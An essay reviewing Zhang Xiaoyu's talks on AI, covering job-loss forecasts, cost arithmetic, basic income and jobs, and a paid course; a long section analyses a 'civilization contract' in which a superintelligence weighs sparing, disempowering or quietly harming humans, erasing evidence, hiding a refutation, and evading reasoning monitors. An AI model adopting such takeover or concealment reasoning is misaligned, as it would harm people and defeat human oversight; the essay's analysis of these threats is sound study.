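# Zhang Xiaoyu's lecture courses and podcast appearances on AI

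## What Zhang told podcast hosts and interviewers about AI and work

Zhang Xiaoyu (张笑宇) is a Chinese independent scholar and writer on the history of technology who argues that AI is becoming a new civilization. Most of the ideas in Zhang's talks come from the book *The Prehistory of AI Civilization* (《AI文明史·前史》). Zhang says machines can replace people in 99% of jobs because they do intellectual work at "doctoral level" for a tiny fraction of what people cost. Zhang's remedy is for society to provide everyone with an income and something to do.

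Zhang discussed AI with Shi Lei (石磊) on 十分吸引, a weekly business podcast. Rephonic's page of audience data for the podcast lists 敏-姐 as the host. The show's other episodes cover gold, dividend stocks, the travel business and the finances of the Yuan, Ming and Qing dynasties, so Zhang was talking mainly to people who follow markets.

Unlike Zhang, Shi Lei emphasized varied adaptation, meaning that people adjust to a new technology in many different ways. A forecast that 99% of jobs will go assumes that all workers can be ranked on one scale of ability and that those below a certain level will be replaced. If people adapt in different ways, some will use the machines, some will move to work the machines do badly, and some will market their work as human-made. Replacement would then be uneven, and a single percentage would be a poor guide to who loses what.

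The show has a fair-sized audience for a Chinese business podcast. It had passed 30,000 subscriptions by September 2025, and Rephonic ranks it 16th among business podcasts on Apple's Chinese chart and 166th overall. These figures cover the whole show, so they don't measure how many people heard Zhang. Its 29 ratings average 4.1 out of 5. Both written reviews are hostile (one listener disliked the guest in episode 24, and the other wanted plainer language), but neither names Zhang.

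### What a million tokens costs

Zhang compares people with machines using the "human equivalent" (人类当量), which measures how many people's intellectual output an AI system matches and at what cost. The unit is the token, a word or part of a word. Language models read and write in tokens, and their use is priced by the token.

The calculation assumes a person produces 200 tokens a minute, roughly the pace of speech, for 16 waking hours a day. That makes 192,000 tokens a day, so a million tokens takes a little over five days and, at 100 yuan a day, costs about 500 yuan. In January 2026, the machine's price in this comparison was 1 yuan for a million tokens. In May it was 1 dollar, or about 7 yuan.

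Zhang's conclusion is that the machine costs one-thousandth as much as the person. The sum doesn't give that. It gives about 1/500 at the January price and about 1/70 at the May price. To reach a thousandth, the person has to earn more:

| Daily pay (yuan) | Human cost of a million tokens (yuan) | Ratio at 1 yuan | Ratio at 7 yuan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 521 | 1/521 | 1/74 |
| 200 | 1,042 | 1/1,042 | 1/149 |
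| 500 | 2,604 | 1/2,604 | 1/372 |
| 1,350 | 7,031 | 1/7,031 | 1/1,004 |

At the January price, "one-thousandth" holds if the worker earns at least 200 yuan a day, which is not high pay for intellectual work. At the May price, the worker would have to earn about 1,350 yuan a day. So "one-thousandth" is a defensible round number for the first version, but it is off by more than a factor of ten for the second unless the worker is well paid.

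The assumption about output is weaker than the one about wages, because nobody produces useful text at talking speed for 16 hours. A translator might deliver 3,000 tokens of finished text a day. At that pace, a million tokens takes 333 days and costs about 33,000 yuan at Zhang's daily rate, which makes the machine look far cheaper than Zhang claims. But not all of the machine's tokens are finished text. A model working on a long task reads files, drafts, checks and starts again, and the customer pays for all of it. If it uses 100 tokens for each one it delivers, a million delivered tokens cost 100 yuan at the January price or 700 at the May price, about 1/330 and 1/50 of the translator's cost.

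These numbers are invented for illustration, but they show how much the answer depends on the assumptions. For text that a model can produce well, the machine is much cheaper than a person. How much cheaper depends on the task, and to find out, an employer would have to price finished jobs, including the cost of someone to check them. Counting tokens also leaves out a great deal of work, such as that of waiters and couriers, who produce hardly any tokens.

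### From "doctoral level" to 99% of jobs

Zhang next argues that a machine can replace anyone less able than it is. Only a small share of people ever reach doctoral level, so a machine that does can replace nearly everyone.

The premise has held up, and if anything it is now too modest. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers from 1859, which Alpöge had found with the company's AI, Claude. The proof is in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). In *后AI时代最重要的问题* ("The most important question of the post-AI era"), the game developer Feng Ji (冯骥, 2026) discussed the news alongside browser games made with Anthropic's model Fable 5.2. Feng had spent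 the same week trying the games, and found many of them astonishingly complete and a few good enough to lose track of time in.

The inference is much weaker. A job consists of many tasks, and a system that is better than a person at the hardest of them may not be able to do the rest, be allowed to, or be worth the cost of installing. If doctoral-level ability were enough, the effect should be clear in the employment figures by now.

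Caixin's *AI Is Freezing Entry-Level Hiring More Than Cutting Jobs* (2026) reports an interview with Zhang Dandan, a professor at Peking University's National School of Development, who found that overall employment and unemployment were stable as of mid-2026. Companies were freezing or cutting outside recruitment rather than dismissing existing staff. Where small layoffs occurred, many of those affected soon found other work.

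This counts somewhat against the 99% figure, but it isn't very reassuring. A hiring freeze harms people who never appear in a layoff count, most of them young. A firm that stops recruiting juniors can also shrink substantially as staff leave, without dismissing anyone. Zhang Dandan's finding fits an early stage of what Zhang Xiaoyu predicts about as well as it fits a mild adjustment that stops there. The two scenarios differ in what happens when the current staff leave, which a stable unemployment rate in June 2026 can't show.

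High youth unemployment in China may not support the darker reading, because the rate was already very high in 2023, when AI models were far weaker. Stephen G., in *China on AI Job Loss*, gives a rate of 21.3% in mid-2023, after which the statistics bureau suspended the series and later resumed it with a new method. The new series reached 18.9% in August 2025 for people aged 16 to 24 who were not in school. Stephen G. also describes a housing collapse and a contraction in low-skilled manufacturing. Wu Hong (吴宏), an adviser to an institute at the Communication University of China, told him that the strain came from "macro-level pressures, rather than isolated technological advances".

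Cheap labour slows replacement too. One Chinese clothing manufacturer bought an automated production line but left it idle because it cost too much to start up and experienced workers still made better clothes. The law also slows replacement somewhat. In a case made public in December 2025, a Beijing arbitrator ruled that a technology company could not dismiss an employee on the grounds that AI had taken over the job. Chinese law allows dismissal after a "material change" in circumstances, but the arbitrator held that such a change must be unforeseeable, like a natural disaster, whereas adopting AI was the company's own choice. The company had to pay 791,815 yuan.

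That ruling may not protect workers much. Firms can wait for people to leave, use short contracts, or hire through agencies, and users of the question-and-answer site Zhihu pointed out that most employees never go to arbitration. More importantly, the ruling only protects people who already have a job. If Zhang Dandan is right, the people harmed are those who haven't been hired yet, and rules about dismissal don't cover them.

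Others also expect very large job losses. At the World Internet Conference in Wuzhen in November 2025, a spokesperson for the AI company DeepSeek said that replacing the vast majority of human jobs could be the measure of the AI revolution's success, and called on AI companies to warn the public which jobs would go first. Feng also thinks that workers can no longer escape automation by moving to other kinds of work. When machines replaced physical labor, people could move into mental work. Now models learn skills faster than schools can teach them, and the intelligence that workers used to sell is becoming an asset owned by those with capital.

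Yet Feng's forecast for the games and media business is closer to Shi Lei's uneven picture than to a clean 99%. In the week of the browser games, *GTA6* was breaking the entertainment industry's revenue records. Feng expects the biggest titles and platforms to take most of the money, small personalised products to occupy the other end, and the people in the middle to be squeezed. His forecast is grim for most people in the trade, but survival in it depends on owning famous titles and the route to the customer, and has little to do with doctoral ability.

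So the 99% figure is best read as a guess about the eventual outcome, with no date. AI's abilities have improved faster than most people expected, which makes the guess more plausible. But how those abilities affect employment depends on wages, law and the habits of firms, which Zhang's argument leaves out.

### Algorithmic judgment and the delivery riders

Algorithms already manage a good deal of work. In Zhang's theory of "algorithmic judgment" (算法审判), they will apply rules neutrally and treat people as people's own conduct suggests they should be treated. Zhang's example is the delivery rider.

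This view has some merit. A dispatch system doesn't favour relatives or get tired at the end of a shift. For someone used to a capricious foreman, a system that applies the same rule to everybody may well be an improvement.

But the history of Chinese delivery platforms is a poor example for Zhang to use. In September 2020 the magazine *Renwu* (人物) published an investigation into riders' working conditions. As Stephen G. recounts, the platforms had been using the "strictest algorithm" to set delivery times, and riders broke traffic rules to arrive "on time". The article caused an outcry, state media criticized the platforms, and in the summer of 2021 the government issued two sets of rules. One required platforms to adopt a "moderate algorithm" (算法取中) with looser time limits and to ensure that riders earned at least the minimum wage. The other required companies to file detailed disclosures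 about their recommendation algorithms.

The old system may have applied the time limit neutrally, since it was the same for every rider. The unfairness lay in where the platform had set the limit, which was a business decision. The limit also undermines the second half of Zhang's definition. A rider who runs a red light looks reckless in the data, but the deadline is a large part of why the rider ran it. In a case like this, an algorithm that treats people according to their conduct will punish them for conduct it brought about.

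Zhang could answer that this system was crude, and that a more intelligent one would see the red light for what it was. That may be true, but it bases the fairness of the judgment on wisdom instead of neutrality, which is a much larger claim. In 2020 and 2021 it was journalists, angry readers and regulators who saw the problem and had the limits changed.

### Paying people, or employing them

A familiar proposal for supporting people if most work disappears is universal basic income (UBI), an unconditional payment to everyone. Zhang wants to add universal basic jobs (UBJ), work created so that everyone can have some. The reasoning is that a job provides more than wages, and people who get only the money may miss the rest.

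Two large cash trials bear on the first half. The American one, backed by OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman, gave 1,000 people on low incomes in Texas and Illinois $1,000 a month for three years from late 2020, while a comparison group of 2,000 got $50 a month. In a July 2024 working paper, Eva Vivalt and colleagues reported that the larger payment lowered the share of people in the labour market by 2 percentage points and cut work by about 1.3 hours a week. Recipients spent more time on leisure, and the quality of their jobs did not improve.

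The Kenyan trial, run with the charity GiveDirectly, gave money to whole villages. Some got about 75 US cents per adult per day for two years, some were promised the same payment for twelve years, and others received a lump sum. Abhijit Banerjee and colleagues reported in 2023 that after about two years, people were not working less overall. They had moved from wage labour into their own small businesses, and the lump sums and the twelve-year promise helped those businesses more than the two-year payments did.

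Neither trial suggests that cash makes people idle on a large scale, but they offer little evidence about the future Zhang worries about, in which people can't find paid work. The recipients could still look for it, and many found it. The villagers who opened shops needed customers with money. Neither trial offered anyone a job, so the case for adding UBJ has to rest on other evidence.

China already uses public employment as a cushion, with mixed results. Many local governments press state-owned enterprises to recruit graduates, and some require that at least half of new hires be recent graduates. Stephen G. quotes a Zhihu user whose company hires hundreds of graduates a year that "the business doesn't need". Most quit or are laid off within a year. A group of economists similarly found in 2023 that employment rose when firms received government subsidies, but the gains reversed a year later.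 Jobs that exist only to employ someone tend to end when the subsidy does. They also seem unlikely to make people feel useful, which is the main reason to prefer a job to a cheque.

The coal industry offers a better precedent. Between 2016 and 2020 the central government set aside 100 billion yuan for an estimated 1.3 million displaced coal workers, and expected local governments to contribute similar sums. In Wuhai, in Inner Mongolia, the money paid for early retirement and severance, and the city attracted chemical firms that by 2020 employed more people than the mines did. These were real jobs in an industry that needed workers, whereas under Zhang's forecast a city would have no such industry to attract.

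The coal programme also gives an idea of the cost. The central government's share alone works out at about 77,000 yuan per worker. China has some 200 million gig workers, many of them drivers and couriers who face competition from robotaxis and drones. Paying each of them the same sum would cost about 15 trillion yuan. Local governments can't afford to help, and some that used to promise their civil servants at least six months' wages a year now promise three.

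Chinese officials and executives have mostly proposed less sweeping measures than UBI or UBJ. Lü Guoquan (吕国泉) of the All-China Federation of Trade Unions pointed to foreign practices China might copy, including a rule against replacing more than 30% of the workers in any one position and an extra tax of 0.5% to 3% to fund unemployment benefits. Liu Qingfeng (刘庆峰), who runs the AI company iFLYTEK, suggested special insurance for people who lose jobs to AI and a grace period of 6 to 12 months before layoffs. These measures would slow the change and make employers bear part of the cost. They are based on the assumption that most people will keep working, which is reasonable given the evidence of 2026 but would not hold if Zhang turns out to be right.

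Feng takes Zhang's scenario seriously but reaches a different answer. Feng argues that AI's abilities derive from what humanity has accumulated over five thousand years, so the companies that own the models have no permanent claim to all of the proceeds. The extra wealth should go to everyone in equal shares, as a dividend. Feng objects to UBI given as charity, because that makes the recipient a supplicant, and argues that people should not have to earn their worth through performance at all.

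That last point is a more direct objection to UBJ than any of the evidence about cost. Zhang would keep the link between work and a place in society by creating work artificially once the market stops supplying it, while Feng would end that link. Which is better depends on whether people miss work itself or the standing that comes with it. A dividend could supply that standing only if people stopped looking down on those without jobs.

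## The argument for a contract between humans and superintelligence

Zhang's remedy for mass unemployment assumes that people will still be in charge. A superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human at nearly all intellectual tasks, might take that power from them and could then decide whether they live or die. Zhang argues that it would have a selfish reason to let them live. Under Zhang's "civilization contract" (文明契约), a more intelligent species spares a less intelligent one. The AI would keep this unsigned contract because breaking it would put the AI in danger later.

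The Tencent Research Institute, part of the Chinese internet company Tencent, published a written version of the argument in August 2025. Zhang has also repeated it in talks.

### Why an AI might not be a hunter in the forest

Many Chinese readers know a much grimmer view of how civilizations treat each other from Liu Cixin's novel *The Dark Forest* (2008), the sequel to *The Three-Body Problem*. In the novel, every civilization wants to survive and keeps growing, but the universe has a limited amount of matter. Two civilizations that discover each other can't be sure of each other's intentions. Even if both are peaceful, each may suspect that the other expects an attack and will strike first. Waiting is also dangerous, because a backward civilization can make a sudden technological leap and overtake an advanced one. The safest course is to destroy any civilization that reveals its position,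 as a frightened hunter in a dark forest might shoot at any sound.

Zhang argues that this theory doesn't apply to language models. Liu's civilizations are strangers with no common language or past, whereas a language model learns from human writing, so Zhang doesn't consider it an alien.

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, takes nearly the opposite view of systems trained in this way. On September 6, 2026, OpenAI published his essay *An Alien Mind*, which the Shanghai news site 观察者网 described in *OpenAI首席科学家拉响警报* (2026) ("OpenAI's chief scientist sounds the alarm"). Pachocki thinks people grow modern AI rather than design it. Engineers feed a network books, scientific papers, conversations and code, and even they can't explain line by line what forms inside it. According to Pachocki, this intelligence arises very differently from a human brain, and no laboratory has solved how to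 monitor it or align it, meaning make it reliably want what people want.

Pachocki's view weakens human confidence in AI more than it weakens Zhang's argument about the forest. The suspicion in Liu's novel is mutual, but a superintelligence that had read everything people wrote would understand them rather well, even if they didn't understand it. Its knowledge matters more than theirs because it would be the one deciding whether to attack, and it would have little reason to do so merely out of uncertainty about what humans were planning.

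But Liu's theory depends on finite matter as well as fear, and a common language doesn't make matter less scarce. Farmers know a great deal about pigs and still slaughter them. Similarly, an AI could understand people perfectly, feel no fear of them, and still want the land and electricity they use. Zhang therefore needs another reason for an AI to leave people alone.

### An enforcer from the future

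People usually keep agreements with each other because the other party can otherwise sue, retaliate or refuse to deal with them again. Zhang argues that humans could do none of this to a superintelligence because they couldn't threaten it.

The philosopher David Hume described this difficulty in *An Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751). He imagined rational creatures living among humans but far too weak to retaliate against them, as humans would be with superintelligence in Zhang's scenario. Hume thought people ought to treat such creatures gently but would owe them no justice, since justice exists among those who have something to gain from it.

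Zhang's way out is to look for an enforcer in the future, using what Zhang calls the "time sequence" (时间序列), the order in which intelligences arise. The argument runs as follows:

1. Superintelligence 1.0 surpasses humans and could destroy them.
2. A later Superintelligence 2.0 may surpass 1.0 in the same way, and 1.0 would then be as helpless as humans are now.
3. When 2.0 decides what to do with 1.0, it can look up how 1.0 treated the species that came before it.
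4. 1.0 can't safely rewrite that history, because a more intelligent successor could detect the tampering.
5. So 1.0 should spare humans, in order to leave a record that gives 2.0 a reason to spare 1.0.

Humans often break bargains of this kind, but Zhang argues that an AI would have better reason to keep its word, because it would live a very long time and know the whole of history. A king who betrays an ally may die before he faces the consequences, while an AI that expects to be around in ten thousand years will probably have to face them.

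The point about long life is good, because the AI would make a sacrifice now by sparing humans and benefit only much later, which only a patient agent would accept. The point about history is weaker, because a machine that knew all of history would also know of many conquerors who broke their promises and prospered. It would learn when betrayal succeeds, which may not be the lesson Zhang intends.

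### The bargain as a decision

The reasoning is easier to test as a sum. What follows is a reconstruction, not Zhang's own formula. Let *p* be the chance that 2.0 copies 1.0's conduct, *V* what 1.0 would save if it survived, and *C* the cost of sparing humans. Then 1.0 should spare them if

*p* × *V* > *C*.

2.0 should count as "copying" 1.0 only if 1.0's conduct changes how 2.0 treats it. If 2.0 would spare 1.0 in any case, or destroy it in any case, 1.0 gains nothing by behaving well. *p* is therefore the product of three probabilities: that a successor appears that 1.0 can't control, that the successor learns what really happened, and that what it learns changes its decision.

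Suppose the chances are 50%, 40% and 10%. Then *p* is 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.1, or 2%. If 1.0 values its future at 1,000 units and loses 1 unit by sparing humans, it spares them because the expected gain is 20 units. The numbers are invented, but changing them one at a time shows what the contract depends on.

| Assumption changed | *p* | *p* × *V* | *C* | Does 1.0 spare humans? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2% | 20 | 1 | Yes |
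| Chance of an uncontrolled successor falls to 1% | 0.04% | 0.4 | 1 | No |
| Chance that 2.0 learns the truth falls to 1% | 0.05% | 0.5 | 1 | No |
| Chance that the truth changes its decision falls to 0.1% | 0.02% | 0.2 | 1 | No |
| Sparing humans costs 50 | 2% | 20 | 50 | No |

In the long run, an AI that could build in space should lose almost nothing by leaving Earth to its inhabitants, because the planet catches only about one part in two billion of the sun's light. Early on, when the AI first became able to get rid of humans, sparing them would mean giving up much more, because every power station and computer it needed would be on Earth among them.

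One could object that 1.0's future might be worth far more than 1,000 units, perhaps millions of times more, and that even a minute *p* would then be enough. But a larger *V* also magnifies the dangers of leaving humans free. They built one superintelligence and could build another. Let *r* be the chance that they make a rival that destroys 1.0. The condition then becomes

*p* × *V* > *C* + *r* × *V*.

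When *V* is enormous, *C* hardly matters, and the decision depends on whether *p* is larger than *r*. In the example, *r* = 3% would reverse the decision, since 1.0 would be risking 30 units to gain 20. However, 1.0 could also solve this problem without killing anyone, by taking away people's laboratories, their computers and their say in what happens next, so the calculation that protects human lives also gives it a reason to take away human freedom.

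### How 1.0 might escape

The most obvious objection is that 1.0 could design 2.0 to be loyal. Pachocki's pessimism helps Zhang answer it. If people can't reliably control a mind more capable than their own, 1.0 may have the same trouble with 2.0. It would be a far better engineer than they are, but it would be working on a far more capable machine. The case for the contract is therefore strongest if alignment stays hard even for a superintelligence.

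A superintelligence could also decline to build a successor. A single AI in control of the world might do so for a very long time, but it would have to police human research indefinitely to stop anyone else from building one. Several competing AIs would find it harder to hold back, since each would fear that another was about to upgrade. Zhang's argument is therefore stronger in a world of competing AIs, though humans could easily be hurt in the competition.

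Zhang directly addresses the possibility that 1.0 could escape by erasing the evidence, saying that 2.0 could detect the erasure. This goes too far as a general claim, because no intelligence can recover a record once every copy and trace is gone. But it is convincing for extinction. Eight billion people would leave behind cities, satellites and radio signals, and 2.0 wouldn't need proof to wonder what had happened to them. Subtler harms are much easier to hide. If 1.0 had spent two centuries discouraging people from having children, the archives might accurately show a peaceful decline in population.

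The hardest problem is why 2.0 should care about precedent. It might consider only whether 1.0 was useful or dangerous, just as people don't decide what to do about wolves by asking how the wolves treated deer. Zhang's logic supplies an answer of sorts, because 2.0 has to worry about a 3.0. But suppose 1.0 has killed off humanity. If 2.0 then destroys 1.0, 3.0 will see an AI that destroyed its predecessor. To protect its own record, 2.0 should spare 1.0 regardless of what 1.0 did. If 1.0 can foresee that, it can kill humans and expect to go unpunished.

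To avoid this, the contract needs a more exact rule: spare those who spared their predecessors, and don't hold it against anyone that they punished a killer. Paul Samuelson's 1958 model of pensions has a similar structure. Each generation of workers supports retired people who will never repay them, and expects the next generation to do the same. Such a scheme can discourage cheating if workers can refuse to support a retired person who never paid in and still keep their own pensions. Zhang's superintelligences would have to arrive at a similar rule without agreeing on it. Their human education might help, since human law and literature often distinguish murder from just punishment, but each would still be risking its life on the assumption that the others had learned the same lesson.

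The chain must also have no known end. If physics sets a limit to intelligence, there will eventually be a last superintelligence with no successor to fear. It has no reason to spare the one before it, which then has no reason to spare the one before that, and so on back to humans. The contract holds only if no AI can be sure that it or its successor will be the last.

### Asking Claude

Zhang discussed with Anthropic's Claude whether an AI that had found a refutation of the theory would hide it.

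The contract protects people only as long as the AI believes in it. An AI that found a flaw and meant to exploit it would have reason to keep quiet, so even if no AI has announced a refutation, that is weak evidence that none exists. An AI that was fond of humans might also keep quiet, to avoid giving a less friendly AI the idea.

For the same reason, what Claude says about its own candour is weak evidence, since a dishonest model might also say that it would share the refutation. Today's Claude is also not the superintelligence in Zhang's story, which has a successor to fear and humanity at its mercy. Asking a model to attack the theory is more useful than asking whether it would admit to having refuted it, because people can check an objection wherever it came from. Neither the loyal successor objection nor the problem with 3.0 takes a superhuman mind to find.

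Researchers can also read the notes a model makes while it reasons, but this check is becoming less dependable. As 观察者网 explains, newer models reason while they use outside tools, talk to different people and work with thousands of other AI agents, and people can no longer easily keep the notes free from interference.

### Ruin by generosity

Zhang raises the further objection that an AI could ruin humanity by giving it fusion power, brain-computer interfaces, and immortality. This would in some ways be worse than extinction because it would look like kindness.

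People who had unlimited energy and never aged might gradually leave every difficult decision to the machine that looked after them. With a brain interface, they might no longer be able to tell its suggestions from their own thoughts. Nobody would have attacked them, and they might be very grateful, so when 2.0 examined the record, it would find a long history of generosity.

The contract doesn't prevent this because "sparing" is such a low standard. Fear of 2.0 gives 1.0 a reason to do the minimum that 2.0 will recognize as decent treatment. A well-run reserve might qualify, and so might a pampered population that no longer decides anything. 1.0 might aim higher if it wanted 2.0 to leave it free as well as alive, but then it would have to let humans keep their independence, including the ability to build a rival, and *r* would go up again. An AI that sincerely wanted to help could do the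 same damage, and no threat from a future AI would deter it, since it wouldn't think it was doing anything wrong.

Zhang also sees AI as the continuation of human civilization, which is in tension with the contract. If AI already carries that civilization forward, then arguably little is lost when humans disappear and machines preserve their culture. 1.0 could then tell 2.0 that it had inherited civilization from humans. To rule out this defense, Zhang would have to hold that the contract protects living people, whether or not their culture survives.

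Researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai proposed a different sort of contract, first in *Fudan Think Tank Report Intelligent-Contract Ethics* (2026) and then in a July report that the Center for Global AI Innovative Governance presented in *Risk Transformation and Ethical Responses in the Age of ASI* (2026). Software would continuously monitor ethical contracts between humans and intelligent robots, people would deliberate over unresolved conflicts, and an ethics committee would ensure that humans make the final decision. This arrangement works only if people can still overrule the machines, whereas Zhang's contract is meant for machines that people can't overrule.

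## The paid course on the sociology of AI, May 2026

On May 16, 2026, Zhang taught a module on the sociology of AI to paying students at the Notesman PPE Academy. The academy is a politics, economics and philosophy programme run by the Chinese business-education publisher Notesman (笔记侠), so the students were probably mostly people in business. The module was about the AI they already use, whereas the civilization contract concerns a superintelligence that doesn't exist yet.

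The class met in Liangzhu, a part of Hangzhou known for the ruins of a city some 5,000 years old. The academy used the setting to advertise the course on April 29 in 笔记侠's *5月,到良渚探寻AI文明的底牌* (2026) ("In May, to Liangzhu to find AI civilization's hole card"). Notesman published notes of the session on May 28, and a separate article by the course's tutor followed on June 1. Since Notesman also sells the programme, any student praise in its notes is closer to advertising than to an independent review.

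### Four principles

Zhang organized the module around four principles. The first is the "human equivalent", the comparison of human and machine costs behind the 99% forecast.

The second principle is the "projection of tacit knowledge". Tacit knowledge is what people know but can't easily put into words. Zhang's abbreviation, CTK, most likely stands for "collective tacit knowledge", a term from the sociologist Harry Collins's *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* (2010). Collins distinguishes it from knowledge that people could write down but haven't, and from bodily knowledge, such as how to balance on a bicycle. Cycling through traffic takes collective tacit knowledge, because the cyclist must know what drivers in that city expect of each other. Collins thought people acquire this only by living in a society, and saw no way for a machine to do the same.

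"Projection" is a good word for what language models have done to that view. People write with the habits of their society, so their texts contain traces of knowledge that nobody set out to record. A model trained on enough text learns how a polite refusal in Chinese differs from one in English, though few people could state the rule. Collins treated fluent conversation as one of the hardest cases, and models can now do it.

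But a projection also loses something, as a shadow loses depth. In *Tacit Signal Infrastructure*, Yuan (2026) grants that current systems are increasingly good at explicit knowledge, such as finding information, summarizing documents and following codified procedures, but argues that high-level expertise also depends on "tacit sensing". If a mechanic can hear that an engine is about to fail but has never described the sound to anybody, a model can't learn it by reading. Yuan aims to build systems that model this kind of sensing over time, so the gap may be temporary.

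The sociologist Gao Bai (高柏) of Duke University came to a similar view from studying factories. In the lecture *科技革命的冲击与文凭逻辑的退场* ("The impact of the technological revolution and the retreat of the logic of diplomas") at Shanghai University on June 15, 2026, Gao said that AI can enter manufacturing only by connecting with each industry's tacit knowledge. Gao also described a shift from language models to "world models", which learn from behaviour in the physical world. Gao had heard the term at self-driving companies such as Pony.ai and WeRide, which simulate how people drive.

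If Zhang's principle is right, a company's unwritten know-how is the part of its business that a general model is least likely to have. The company might then want its staff to write everything down, but they have good reason to be less keen, since a complete record of how they work could be used to train their replacement.

The third principle, "interaction as interface", can be read as a claim about how people will use software. Gao notes that even computers once served only people who followed a particular programming language. Menus and icons later made computers easier to use, but users still had to learn where to find each program's functions. With a language model, they can describe the result they want, and the system chooses the steps.

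This suits open-ended work better than routine work. Users have to guess what a program can do when there is only an empty text box instead of a menu, and a button marked "pay 500 yuan" is harder to misunderstand than a sentence. Users who hand over the steps also hand over decisions, which is why Gao thinks the boundary between people and their tools is blurring. If a manager asks an agent to "sort out the suppliers" and it cancels a contract, it would be unclear whose decision that was.

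The last principle is the "free association of AI natives". "AI natives" are presumably people for whom working with AI is second nature. "Free association" recalls the *Communist Manifesto* (1848), in which Marx and Engels look forward to an association where each person's free development is the condition for everyone's. On that reading, people who are good with AI could work together by choice, without an employer to organize them.

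Economics offers some support. Ronald Coase argued in *The Nature of the Firm* (1937) that companies exist partly because it is costly to find people, negotiate with them and check their work for every separate task. If AI greatly lowers those costs, a few people with software agents might do the work of a department. But the same tools make large companies easier to run, so firms could grow as well as shrink.

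Gao's evidence is also mixed on this point. Several large Chinese technology companies have started recruiting technical talent straight from high school, and Gao advises students without elite degrees to use AI to produce work they can show. That would give people opportunities they didn't have before, but mostly to work for an employer.

Ownership is a bigger difficulty. Marx and Engels expected their association to follow common ownership of the means of production, but AI natives rent theirs from the company that owns the model. That company can raise the price or change the rules, and a freelance team that can't work without the model would depend on it much as the delivery riders depended on their platforms.

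### A debate among agents

Zhang also demonstrated how AI can help a researcher. In AIgora, AI agents debate a question in assigned roles. The name combines "AI" with "agora", the Greek word for a public square.

Academic researchers have built similar tools. *ARGSBASE* (Turkstra, Nabhani and Al-Khatib, 2026) describes a system in which a moderator agent assigns roles to several language models and decides whose turn it is. The user joins the discussion and sees running summaries of points of agreement and open questions. The system's stated purpose is to foster the user's critical thinking.

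That is a modest goal, and AIgora probably serves it well. A business owner who is attached to a plan can hear from a sceptical banker, a rival and an unhappy customer within minutes. Whether the debate gets closer to the truth depends on how independent the agents are. Suppose five agents each have a 70% chance of answering a yes-or-no question correctly. If their errors are independent, a majority vote is right about 84% of the time. If they all make the same errors, it is right 70% of the time, and the other four agents make the answer seem more certain without making it more accurate. Agents running on one model are likely to share many errors, whatever roles they play.

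Experiments partly support this. Yilun Du and colleagues reported in 2023 that letting several copies of a model debate improved their answers to arithmetic and factual questions. A year later, Andries Smit and colleagues found that debate didn't reliably do better than simpler methods, such as asking one model several times and taking the most common answer. To trust AIgora's conclusions, one would want to see it compared with such methods on questions with known answers. It would also help to swap the roles, because if the side that speaks last usually wins, the format is deciding the outcome.

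### A private library and 2,500 years of texts

Zhang's personal knowledge base is a more everyday tool. It searches a person's own notes and documents, and a model answers from what it finds. This is useful for anyone who has forgotten much of what they have read. The main risk is that the model fills a gap with something plausible, which the owner may then mistake for an old note. Each answer should therefore link to the passage it is based on. A simple test is to ask about things the collection doesn't contain and count how often the system reports that it found nothing.

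The next, more ambitious demonstration was a study of 2,500 years of Chinese texts in three hours. That speed is believable, given Gao's experience with AI tools. To prepare for a month of fieldwork in Shenzhen, Gao spent about a week using them to gather some 300,000 characters of background material. Gao then asked an AI system 14 questions about Shenzhen's industries and policy debates between 1980 and 1985. Working from a database of local documents, the system produced more than 300 pages of analysis in two or three days. Gao estimates that the same work in a library would have taken at least two years, but also calls hallucination, the invention of false but plausible material, a major risk.

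Gao's study covered one city over six years and used a database that a research team had built for it. Studying 2,500 years of texts raises problems that faster reading doesn't solve. Many early texts survive only in later copies, and scholars disagree about the dates of the originals. Far more survives from the centuries after printing spread, so an idea may seem to become more popular only because fewer books were lost. Words also change meaning. In the Zhou dynasty, 国 (*guo*) could mean a walled capital or a lord's domain, but it now means a country. A model that reads the modern sense into the old texts would wrongly find nationalism in them.

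A three-hour survey is still useful for finding research questions, and a historian could run ten of them before choosing one to pursue. To rely on the results, other scholars would need the list of texts with their dates, the instructions Zhang gave the model, and a sample of passages to classify without seeing the model's answers. If they checked 200 passages and found 20 errors, the true error rate would probably lie between 7% and 15%. They would also need to know which periods the errors came from, since a 10% error rate spread evenly over the centuries would distort the results less than one concentrated in the earliest texts.

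### China and Europe on a grid of hexagons

Zhang's other research demonstration was a simulation of why China has so often been politically united and Europe has not. It divides the map into hexagons.

Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and colleagues published a well-known model of this kind in *The Fractured-Land Hypothesis* (2023). Each hexagon starts as a small state. States fight their neighbours, winners absorb losers, and large states sometimes break up. Mountains and other obstacles make conquest harder, while fertile land makes a state stronger. In repeated runs, China tends to unify and Europe tends to stay divided. The economists found that either the terrain or the location of fertile land, in particular the large productive plain in northern China, was enough by itself to produce this result.

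Zhang's version shows that building such a model no longer takes a team of specialists. It is weaker as evidence about history. A language model that helps to write the simulation has very likely read about the earlier one, so if the two agree, it may be because Zhang's is partly a copy. It is also easy to adjust the settings until China unifies, especially when the outcome is already known.

A fair test would fix the settings first, run the model hundreds of times, and then apply it to a region that wasn't used to design it. If mountains are supposed to explain the outcome, removing them should change it. The model should also reproduce periods of division. China was divided for most of the period from 220 to 589, so a simulation in which it unifies early and never breaks up would get the history wrong, even though it correctly ends with a unified China.

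### How long the coachmen had

Zhang argues that AI is a reason to worry about jobs, and compares it with the arrival of the motor car. Coachmen had a generation to adapt, Zhang says, whereas AI has advanced within a few years.

That overstates how slowly the change came in the early twentieth century, at least in big cities. Motor buses began to compete seriously with London's horse buses around 1905, and the city's largest operator, the London General Omnibus Company, withdrew its last horse bus in October 1911. A driver who was thirty in 1905 therefore had about six years. The change was far slower in the American countryside. The number of horses and mules peaked at about 26 million in the 1910s and was still around 3 million in 1960.

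The comparison also depends on the starting date. Karl Benz's patent of 1886 and the last General horse bus were twenty-five years apart, which is a generation. But that is the time from an invention to the disappearance of a job, while "a few years" for AI is how long the machines took to become capable. Chinese employment was still stable in mid-2026, so the equivalent period for AI hasn't ended.

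Many of the London drivers could also find work driving motor buses. Zhang next discusses why such openings might disappear.

### Longer and shorter supply chains

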